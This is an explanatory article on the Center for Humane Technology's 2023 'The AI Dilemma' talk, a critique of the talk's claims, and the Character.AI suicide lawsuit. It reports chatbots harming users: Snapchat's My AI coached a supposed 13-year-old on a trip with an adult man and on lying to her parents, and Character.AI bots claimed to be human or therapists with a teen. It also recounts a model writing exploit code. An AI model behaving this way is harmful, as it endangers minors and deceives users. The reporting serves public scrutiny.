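# The Center for Humane Technology on AI: "The AI Dilemma", its policy briefs and its part in chatbot lawsuits

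## The 2023 talk: where it came from and what it argued

The Center for Humane Technology is a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns about the effects of consumer technology on users and society. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in 2018. It became known for criticising social media, then turned to artificial intelligence with "The AI Dilemma", a talk Harris and Raskin gave on 9 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

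The Center's ideas predate its founding. In 2013 Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, shared a presentation urging the company to distract people less and respect their attention, and it spread widely. A year later he introduced "Time Well Spent" at a TEDx event in Brussels. The slogan, which he had worked out with James Williams and Joe Edelman, meant that designers should build around what people need and value instead of counting the minutes they spend on a device. Harris left Google in December 2015 to campaign, and by 2018 Mark Zuckerberg was using the slogan to describe a redesign of Facebook. The founders reached their largest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which all three appeared and which 38 million households watched in its first month. The Center is small for an organisation with that reach. In 2024 it had 17 staff, took in about $3.6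 million and spent about $6.3 million.

Its central idea concerns engagement, the time and attention that users give a product. A company that lives on advertising earns more when people stay longer, so companies compete to hold their users with endless feeds, alerts and rewards that arrive unpredictably, as on a slot machine. A firm that makes its app less absorbing loses users to rivals that don't. On this view, the competition itself causes the damage, and would do so even if everyone involved meant well. Harris and Raskin told their audience in 2023 that treating addiction, disinformation and poor mental health as separate problems is like playing whack-a-mole, because the competition that causes them continues.

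### From social media to AI

According to the Center's page on *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the AI industry brought their worries to the Center in the spring of 2023. The Center does not name them. On stage, Harris said he felt as though it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had telephoned from inside the Manhattan Project to ask for outside help. He explained that "Oppenheimer" stood for a large number of worried people in the industry, some of them perhaps in the room. He and Raskin had turned those worries into slides. According to the notes for the Center's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, they had shown the slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The recorded version, introduced by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was the "culmination" of those showings.

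The speakers began with three rules. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities. Raskin said nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on the market, and then the jurist Louis Brandeis had to invent one. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate, since no single one of them can stop it. Together, the rules imply that a new technology leaves a gap in the law that good intentions inside a company will not fill.

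Harris then described social media as "first contact", humanity's first meeting with AI. When someone scrolls through TikTok, a system predicts which video will keep them scrolling. Harris blamed this fairly simple use of AI for addiction, shortened attention spans, the sexualisation of children, polarisation, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. "Second contact" is society's meeting with generative AI, which makes new text, images and sound. The main form of generative AI is the large language model, which is trained to predict text and can then write, answer questions and converse. As a mnemonic, Raskin called the first contact curation AI and the second creation AI.

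The speakers expected the second meeting to be worse because of a change that began in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Until then, Raskin said, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation were separate disciplines with separate textbooks. A transformer learns by predicting words that have been removed from a text, and the same method works on other material because everything can be handled as language. An image becomes a row of patches, a recording becomes a string of small sounds, and brain scans and DNA also become sequences with parts to predict.

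As a result, Harris and Raskin said, researchers who had been making gains of two or three per cent in separate fields were now all improving the same technology. They also said that a system that treats everything as language can turn one kind of data into another, such as a sentence into a picture, a brain scan into the image a person is looking at, or the Wi-Fi signals in a room into the positions of the people in it. Computer code is a language too, and Raskin had pasted code from an email server into a GPT model and asked for a program to exploit the code's weaknesses, which the model wrote. Harris suggested that combining this ability with the Wi-Fi result would turn household routers into cameras that see through walls.

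The pair coined the name "Gollem" for these systems, from "generative large language multimodal models". It also alludes to the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that comes to life. Harris said the systems showed abilities nobody had built in, but that he was not claiming they had minds or goals of their own. The examples were arithmetic that appears abruptly as a model grows, answers in Persian from a model trained to answer questions only in English, and a knowledge of chemistry that people discovered in ChatGPT after its release.

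The speakers linked AI to the Center's older work through what they called the "race to intimacy". They predicted that chatbot companies would compete to be a user's closest relationship, as social media companies had competed for attention. Harris pointed to Replika, an AI companion (a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant). Raskin added a thought experiment called "AlphaPersuade", after AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Two AI systems each get a secret topic and play millions of rounds, and whichever gets the other to speak well of its topic is rewarded. He said that existing technology could do this and would produce something more persuasive than any human, but he did not point to anyone who had built it.

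### The argument as a set of premises

Harris and Raskin did not number their premises, and the talk runs on examples more than on inference. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Social media companies competed for engagement, and the competition did wide harm that none of them intended.
2. AI developers now compete in the same way, to release products quickly and to win the most intimate place in users' lives.
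3. Their systems can do far more than a feed algorithm, including things their makers neither planned nor know about.
4. No developer can leave the race alone without losing to the others.
5. Change is still possible, because AI has not yet become entangled with childhood, elections and the economy as social media has.

So developers need a common agreement, soon, to release these systems more slowly.

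The talk's analogy between AI and social media depends on its claim that AI developers compete as Facebook and TikTok did. This claim has two versions in the talk. The first is about what products are designed to do, and it fits a companion app well, because an app that earns more the longer people talk to it has the same incentive as a video feed. The second is only that companies release products before they understand them, for fear that a rival will get there first. Harris himself said that second contact is "not even optimizing for anything particularly", which is an odd thing to say if optimising for engagement did the damage the first time. A general chatbot sold for a flat monthly fee may even cost its maker money with each extra hour of use. For such products the analogy supports only a warning about speed, which is reasonable but could equally come from the history of drugs or aircraft.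 How well the analogy holds therefore depends on how AI companies make their money, which was far from settled in March 2023.

The premise about social media has since gained some support in the courts. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $12 billion to Utah and other states in a settlement over social media addiction among teenagers (Hill, 2026, *Meta to pay $12B to Utah, other states*). A US appeals court has also allowed thousands of lawsuits over addictive design to proceed against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap (KSL, *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*). But a settlement is not a finding of fact, and these cases concern young people's compulsive use. They don't establish that engagement algorithms broke democracy, which Harris put on the same list.

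Harris opened the talk, before the three rules, by telling the audience that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI at 10% or more. He asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds of crashing, and he repeated the figure near the end. Extinction is not part of the premises above, however. In between, Raskin described the scenario in which AI surpasses humans, improves itself and kills everyone while carrying out a badly worded wish. He called this a real concern but said it was "not what we're here to talk about". The statistic, whatever its accuracy, is about losing control of AI, so it adds urgency to the argument about commercial rivalry without supporting any step of it. A listener could easily have left thinking the talk was about the scenario the speakers had put aside.

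### The Snapchat demonstration

Harris cited My AI as an example of the race to deploy. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, had just released the chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology and pinned to the top of a user's list of friends. Harris observed that My AI keeps replying after ten at night, when a user's friends have stopped.

Raskin had tested the chatbot that day, posing as a 13-year-old girl. He wrote that she had met a man on Snapchat who was 18 years older and was taking her on a romantic trip out of state over her thirteenth birthday. The chatbot's replies were cheerful throughout. When Raskin wrote that the two were planning to have sex for the first time, it advised her to wait until she was ready and practise safe sex, then suggested candles or music to set the mood. Harris posted the results on Twitter the next day. Dazed's *Snapchat virtual friend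 My AI is a Black Mirror episode* reproduces his post, in which he added that the chatbot had explained how to lie to her parents about the trip.

A single conversation by an adult looking for trouble shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Others found similar failures. Within the week, a Washington Post reporter posing as a 15-year-old got advice on hiding the smell of alcohol, and reviewers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, wrote in their review, *My AI*, that they could still "easily recreate" such results after the early publicity. About six weeks after the launch, Snap responded in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* that many of the problems came from people trying to trick the chatbot, and that only 0.01% of replies were "non-conforming". That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Snap counted replies that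 referred to such things as violence, drug use or sexually explicit terms, while the advice about candles was a problem because of who was asking. Snap also began giving My AI users' birthdates so that it would take their age into account even if they never mentioned it, though the girl in Raskin's conversation had mentioned hers.

The speakers said Snapchat had perhaps 100 million users under 25, but they left out that only paying subscribers could use My AI on 9 March, which weakens their example. Snap opened My AI to everyone on 19 April. In written answers to the US Senate, Snap's chief executive later put the number of daily users aged 13 to 17 at about 60 million, a worldwide average for 2023 (Spiegel, 2024). The mass exposure of children that Harris described therefore began about six weeks after the talk.

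On 21 March Bennet (2023), a US senator, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Google, Microsoft and Meta to ask how they protected young users, citing Harris's post as his source for the 13-year-old's conversation. Regulators acted later and on other grounds. In June 2023 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened an inquiry into whether Snap had properly assessed My AI's privacy risks before launch, and that October it served a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) reports that it closed the case in May 2024, after Snap produced a risk assessment that complied with the law. Its *Other decisions* (2024) adds that Snap had broken no rule by failing to consult the ICO beforehand.

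In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, referred to the Justice Department a complaint about My AI and its alleged harm to young users. The agency explained in *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) that the investigation grew out of a check on Snap's compliance with an older privacy settlement. It did not make the complaint public. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, Ferguson (2025) objected that the complaint misread the statute and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. His dissent mattered more than most because he was about to become the agency's chair, as Grande (2025) noted in *FTC Elevates Snap AI Chatbot Case To DOJ*.

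Utah sued Snap on 30 June 2025 over My AI, as well as addictive design, drug sales and sextortion, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). West Virginia followed on 5 November 2026. Its complaint describes a user who said she was 12, planned to meet a man of 31 and received tips on making her first sexual encounter romantic, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). The complaint attributes this exchange to testing that The Washington Post reported, but the details are so close to Raskin's conversation that the two are probably the same. The states have yet to prove the allegations in either suit.

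### What the speakers asked for

After an hour of warnings, the speakers made a modest request. Harris said that the AI safety experts they had consulted wanted above all to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models. He added that this did not mean stopping research or ceasing to build AI. The speakers argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it to the public, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, so that citizens would no longer have to prove it dangerous. Since no company could slow down alone, the companies would have to negotiate. The speakers also wanted a televised public discussion among laboratory heads, safety experts and civic figures, modeled on the debate that American television broadcast after *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war.

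Raskin relayed two more specific proposals, both prompted by a model that Facebook had released to researchers 13 days earlier and that somebody had promptly leaked. One was that developers should check who is getting their models, as banks check their customers. The other was that a company that releases a model should pay for the harm the model causes, even if it leaked. Raskin compared this to a parent paying for something a child breaks in a supermarket. The proposal goes further than product liability, under which a maker answers for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning. The developer would owe damages even if the model worked exactly as designed and a stranger misused a stolen copy. Neither speaker claimed to have a finished plan, and Harris said that they did not know the answer.

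Thirteen days after the talk, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter with a different demand. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Harris, Raskin, Wozniak and the director of *The Social Dilemma* signed it.

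Harris and Raskin had proposed restricting the release of AI systems but not research, whereas the letter would have restricted the largest training runs and left existing products alone, as the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Under the talk's proposal, a laboratory could have kept training a successor to GPT-4 but would have had to keep it out of apps like Snapchat until it could show it was safe. The letter would have let My AI stay in Snapchat. A person can consistently support both proposals, and the letter also called for liability for harm that AI causes. But it emphasizes powerful systems that nobody can control, the concern the speakers had said they were not there to discuss, so it is a poor guide to what the Center's founders had asked for two weeks before. The two signatures are weak evidence of a change of mind, since the institute's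 staff wrote the text and most signatories first saw it when asked to sign.

### How the talk spread

Before the talk was recorded, Harris and Raskin had already presented it in New York and Washington to people who run institutions and newsrooms. They then made the argument to general readers in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom they had quoted on stage as saying that AI is to the symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. The extract in Lohre's *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future* shows that the essay opens with the aeroplane whose engineers doubt its safety, so it too puts the extinction figure first. Harris and Raskin later received invitations to speak at the AI Insight Forum that Senator Chuck Schumer convened in Washington, according to a later episode of *Your Undivided Attention*.

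Within a few podcast episodes of the talk, the Center put its YouTube audience at 1.6 million, and it now gives a total of 3.6 million views. It also credits the talk with informing briefings to governors, bringing the phrase "the AI race" into mainstream conversation and encouraging safety teams inside AI companies to push harder. These are the Center's own claims, on a page that ends with a request for donations, and it gives a figure only for the views.

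## Checking the talk's claims and the charge of spreading panic

### The extinction figure

Harris opened with the statistic that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control. It comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran in the summer of 2022. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. To fit in more questions, the group put most of them to random subsets of respondents. The question Harris relied on asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%.

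Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 162 people answered that question. Critics have therefore said that "half of AI researchers" means 81 people. That number is a minimum, since a median of 10% means that at least half of those who answered said 10% or more.

Harris's wording was careless in two places. His "AI researchers" were authors from two conferences who chose to reply, and "go extinct" leaves out disempowerment, in which people could survive but no longer run their own affairs. The New York Times essay that he and Raskin wrote with Harari included disempowerment, but implied that more than 700 people had answered the question. Harris had also picked the higher of two results. That result was for loss of control, but when AI Impacts asked another random group about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route,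 the median was 5%. Loss of control is only one of those routes, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. AI Impacts suggested that the inconsistency came from noise, or from people finding a more detailed story more believable.

The small sample matters less than the critics suggest. AI Impacts also asked how advanced AI would turn out for humanity in the long run, and 559 people answered. Of these, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and a quarter put the chance at zero.

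In October 2023 the group repeated the survey with authors from six publication venues and heard from 2,778 of them, 15% of those it contacted. Grace and colleagues found that 51% of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control question put the chance at 10% or more. Harris's statistic, when worded correctly, therefore held up in a sample four times as large. Other wordings of the question gave lower figures, down to 38% for the "extremely bad" outcome. Still, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and more of them wanted AI progress to speed up (39%) than to slow down (35%).

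Some critics doubt that the respondents represent the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Others suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the second complaint well. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and the median answer was 5% both for people who had given the subject little or no thought and for everyone else. These points don't address Mitchell's objection, which is about who counts as an AI researcher.

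A harder problem is that Harris's aeroplane comparison makes the 10% seem more precise than it is. An aircraft engineer who expects a crash can point to tests and accident records, whereas these researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. They also cite a 2022 study in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

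*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, but it counts against any suggestion that extinction is the field's main worry.

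People inside the industry now give such estimates openly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that figures like his sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is zero. In November Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Researchers are better placed to say what they want done than to estimate the chance of extinction.

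### Abilities that appear suddenly

Raskin said that GPT models had acquired theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. He said they had none in 2018 and almost as much as a nine-year-old by November 2022, and that researchers had noticed only the month before the talk.

The ages match those in a February 2023 paper by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Kosinski gave the models short stories like those psychologists use with children. In one, a woman reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she cannot see into. A model passes if it predicts that she expects chocolate. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of a seven-year-old, and the November version solved 93%, which he compared to that of a nine-year-old.

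Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent. The woman could now see the popcorn, but the November model still predicted she would believe the bag held chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should outweigh a high average score, because a system that tracked beliefs would not fail in this way.

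Kosinski, whose research the talk relied on, then tightened his test. In the version published in 2024, a model got credit for a task only if it handled eight variants of the story correctly, including some in which the character knows the truth. The November 2022 model's score fell to 20%, while GPT-4 scored 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. By that test, the talk's claim was wrong about the model it described but closer to the truth about GPT-4, which OpenAI released five days after the talk.

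Later work distinguishes passing such tests from using the ability. Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or beat them on false beliefs and hints, but did worse at recognising a faux pas. Gu and colleagues, in *SimpleToM* (2024), found that models could state that a shopper did not know the crisps in a sealed can were mouldy, but often predicted that she would behave as if she knew. The models in both studies are now at least about two years old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

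Raskin argued more broadly that abilities such as arithmetic arrive abruptly as models grow, and that nobody can say when or why. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Jeff Dean of Google and colleagues, supports this with dozens of examples. It also contains the sentence Harris quoted from Dean, that there are few compelling explanations for these abilities.

Seven weeks after the talk, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) whether the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tests. For example, a ten-digit answer might count as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, then gets the whole answer right with probability p to the tenth power. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score goes from about 0.1% to 11%, and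 at 0.95 it reaches 60%. The scores appear to leap even though the skill improves steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the leaps they examined mostly turned into smooth curves.

This explains many of the examples but perhaps not all. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even with scoring that gave partial credit. For someone using a model, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The dispute matters most for Raskin's claim that nobody can predict these jumps, because where the underlying skill rises smoothly, a developer who measures it can see the jump coming.

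### AI that makes stronger AI

"Nukes don't make stronger nukes," Raskin said. "But AI makes stronger AI." He gave three examples, but none showed an AI system improving itself without limit.

One was a model that generates its own training data and keeps what helps. The description fits *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), by Huang and colleagues at Google. They had a model answer each question many times, took the most common answer, and trained the model on the reasoning behind it. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 74% to 82%. This gain was useful, but it does not establish Raskin's further claim that a model could repeat the process "auto-recursively".

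The second example was a model that "makes 25% of code 2.5x faster". Madaan, Shypula and colleagues reported almost exactly those figures in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), but for programs that people had written for contests. Such programs are short and self-contained, unlike the software used to train AI. Raskin conceded that nobody had yet fully applied the method to AI.

His third example has held up best. He suggested that OpenAI had built Whisper, its speech recogniser, to turn YouTube videos and podcasts into training text. In April 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained GPT-4 on the transcripts.

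By 2026 the evidence was much stronger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects figures from the laboratories. Anthropic's researchers estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also found that the model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

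These figures measure different things, and the fourfold estimate is the weakest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that the estimate is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with the AI tools of the day, yet believed the tools had made them faster. OpenAI's figure shows how heavily its researchers use AI, but not how much sooner the next model arrives. The comparison of research decisions is better evidence because it sets the model's choices against those of people doing the same job.

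In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, add that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Raskin had predicted a "double exponential" based on a few small papers. He was right about the direction well before he had the evidence for it, but the rate is still in dispute.

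### "The last human election"

Raskin also said that 2024 would be "the last human election". He explained that people would still stand for office, but as figureheads, and that "whoever has the greater compute power will win". AI would write the messages, test them across the whole population, and run bots that befriended voters over years to persuade them.

Much of the commentary on this prediction asks whether AI disrupted the 2024 elections. It mostly did not. In January of that year, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call imitating Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the primary, much like the voice cloning the talk had described. But in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found little sign that such fakes were widespread. They judged that half of their cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people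 could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no good evidence that AI content had changed the result of the US presidential election, though their data were limited.

None of this strictly refutes Raskin, because his prediction that 2024 would be the last human election is about the elections that follow. The better test is whether AI can persuade voters in the way he described, and two large experiments published in December 2025 are directly relevant to that question.

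In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations took place shortly before the 2024 election, and participants rated the candidates before and after. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

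*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive versions made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

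The second experiment is the closest anyone has come to the talk's "AlphaPersuade". The researchers trained a scoring system on which replies had changed people's minds, then used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This made the chatbot more persuasive, but the same training also made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. That weakens the prediction that computing power will decide elections. If cheap models can do this, every campaign can have one, and the advantages may partly cancel out.

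In both experiments, the participants had also agreed to talk about politics with a machine. A campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so, and undecided voters could end the conversation at any time. The friendly bot that works on someone for six years would avoid that problem, but neither experiment tested anything like it. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Raskin's, that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift some voters more than an advertisement does.

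### The charge of panic

Steven Levy, a technology journalist, saw the New York showing of the talk and wrote about it for WIRED in *How to Start an AI Panic* (2023). He thought many of the speakers' points were valid but the presentation was one-sided. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies press coverage of technology, was harsher in Techdirt. She saw the talk as moral panic, objected to its use of monsters, and argued that such scenarios distract from the harm AI is already doing.

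The talk did mention benefits. Near the start, Raskin described his own work on using AI to decode animal communication, and a Spanish tutor he had made with ChatGPT in 15 minutes. Harris said AI would bring medical discoveries and might help break down microplastics. Levy's complaint still holds, because the speakers named the benefits without weighing them. Harris said the dangers "undermine all the other benefits", assuming what a balanced talk would have had to examine.

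Two months later the Center took up the point in *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), an episode of its podcast. The first of its five "myths" is that the good AI does will outweigh the bad. The Center asked in reply how many of AI's solutions a "broken, dysfunctional society" could use. That question is a reason for doubt, but the Center gave no estimate, and the same doubt would apply equally to any other useful invention. The Center has a better answer to the idea that companies can make AI safe only by releasing it quickly. It distinguishes testing a product with real people from building it into services that the economy then comes to depend on. None of the five myths concerns the accuracy of the talk's own figures.

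Weiss-Blatt's objection to the monster imagery is partly a matter of taste. Harris and Raskin spoke of an "engagement monster", an "alien" and a golem, while saying that the systems had no minds or goals of their own. Listeners are likely to remember the golem better than the disclaimer. Vivid language doesn't make a claim false, but the talk also contained factual errors, and these follow a pattern. The speakers took results from real studies and made them more alarming by leaving out the conditions that limited them. For example, they dropped the word "disempowerment" and the fact that the faster code came from programming contests.

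The charge that the talk distracted from present harms is only half right. Harris told the audience that he and Raskin were not talking about bias, fairness or automated jobs, the present harms that many of AI's critics cared about most. He also listed deepfakes, although the pair had just spent several minutes on them. But the talk did cover other present harms, including cloned voices in telephone scams and a chatbot giving advice to a supposed 13-year-old. Researchers shared some of these worries. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the 11 scenarios.

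The word "panic" fits best near the end of the talk, where the speakers prepared the audience for disagreement. Raskin told listeners that friends would call them crazy and ask them to point to the harm, and that it would feel "almost like the rest of the world is gaslighting you". Asking for evidence of harm is a reasonable response to a warning, and his remarks gave listeners a way to dismiss the request before anyone made it.

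## The Center's part in lawsuits over chatbot harm

Harris and Raskin predicted in 2023 that chatbot companies would compete for intimacy with their users. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued one such company over the death of her son, and the Center advised her lawyers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, and withdrew from his family and from school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

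His mother, Megan Garcia, filed suit in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, according to the stamp on her complaint. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, the company's founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The Center's *Litigation Case Study* puts the filing in November, perhaps through confusion with an amended complaint, which Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* dates to 9 November. Two legal organisations brought the case. The Social Media Victims Law Center was founded in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to users, and the Tech Justice Law Project litigates against technology companies more widely.

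In its press release on the suit, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, the Tech Justice Law Project credited the Center with "expert consultation". The Center was neither a party nor counsel. It says its staff researched the design of Character.AI and similar chatbots and taught the lawyers how the technology worked. It says they also helped shape the public argument that a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, had pushed the company into releasing an unsafe product, and presented their analysis of the case to officials, including the European Commission and a conference of state attorneys general.

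It is hard to judge how much the Center contributed to the result. Lawyers had already treated apps as defective products in the social media litigation, so that idea need not have come from the Center. Its most likely contribution is the emphasis on human-like design, which its case study discusses first. The Center also counts more than 150 news reports on the case by June 2025, but a mother suing over her son's death would have drawn reporters anyway.

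### Suing over design

Garcia's lawyers relied mainly on product liability. This was difficult because they argued that a long series of conversations had harmed Sewell, and American judges generally do not treat words or ideas as products. Character Technologies could cite earlier suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, as Courthouse News reported.

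The lawyers therefore concentrated on choices the company had made before any conversation began. The app did not check users' ages, and it gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content. Its characters stuttered to seem nervous, showed typing dots as a person would, and often insisted they were real people when asked. Some called themselves therapists. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. A claim that a company should have checked a boy's age does not depend on what a chatbot later wrote to him, so it is much harder to answer with a free-speech defense.

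Garcia also alleged that the company had a motive to keep Sewell talking, even though he paid a flat $9.99 a month. According to her, his conversations were valuable in themselves because the company used his data to hold his attention and so collect more data for its models. The allegation never went to trial, but if it is right, the Center's argument about engagement can apply to a chatbot that isn't funded by advertising.

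She named Google because Shazeer and De Freitas had worked there on LaMDA, the language model that she alleged Character.AI was developed from. The two men wanted to release LaMDA in 2021, but Google refused on safety grounds, and they left to found their own company. Google later supplied that company with specialised computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Her lawyers argued that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped the company distribute it. They also sought to hold the founders personally liable, arguing that the two had controlled the company so completely that its acts were theirs.

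The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output because users have a right to receive it. They also argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product, and that they had owed Sewell no legal duty. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it computing services did not amount to helping it do wrong. Character.AI also pointed to its safety measures, some of which it announced on the day Garcia sued, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. Those may protect later users, but they don't address a claim about the version Sewell used.

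### The order of 21 May 2025

The defendants filed motions to dismiss. A judge decides such motions by assuming that the alleged facts are true and asking whether they support a plausible legal claim. In her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother had not been present.

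On free speech, Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the seller could not serve. But the company still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. Its lawyers had compared the chatbots with video game characters, which have constitutional protection, but in Conway's view had not explained what made the two alike.

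Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett wrote that when a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular message, the algorithm carries out a human decision about what to express. She doubted that this is also true when the owners ask a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output more closely resembled the second case, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

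Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She drew on a Florida case in which someone struck by a Lyft driver had blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The court in that case had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in it and not any idea it expressed. Under this distinction, the lack of age checks is a matter of design, while the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide, taken by themselves, are expression.

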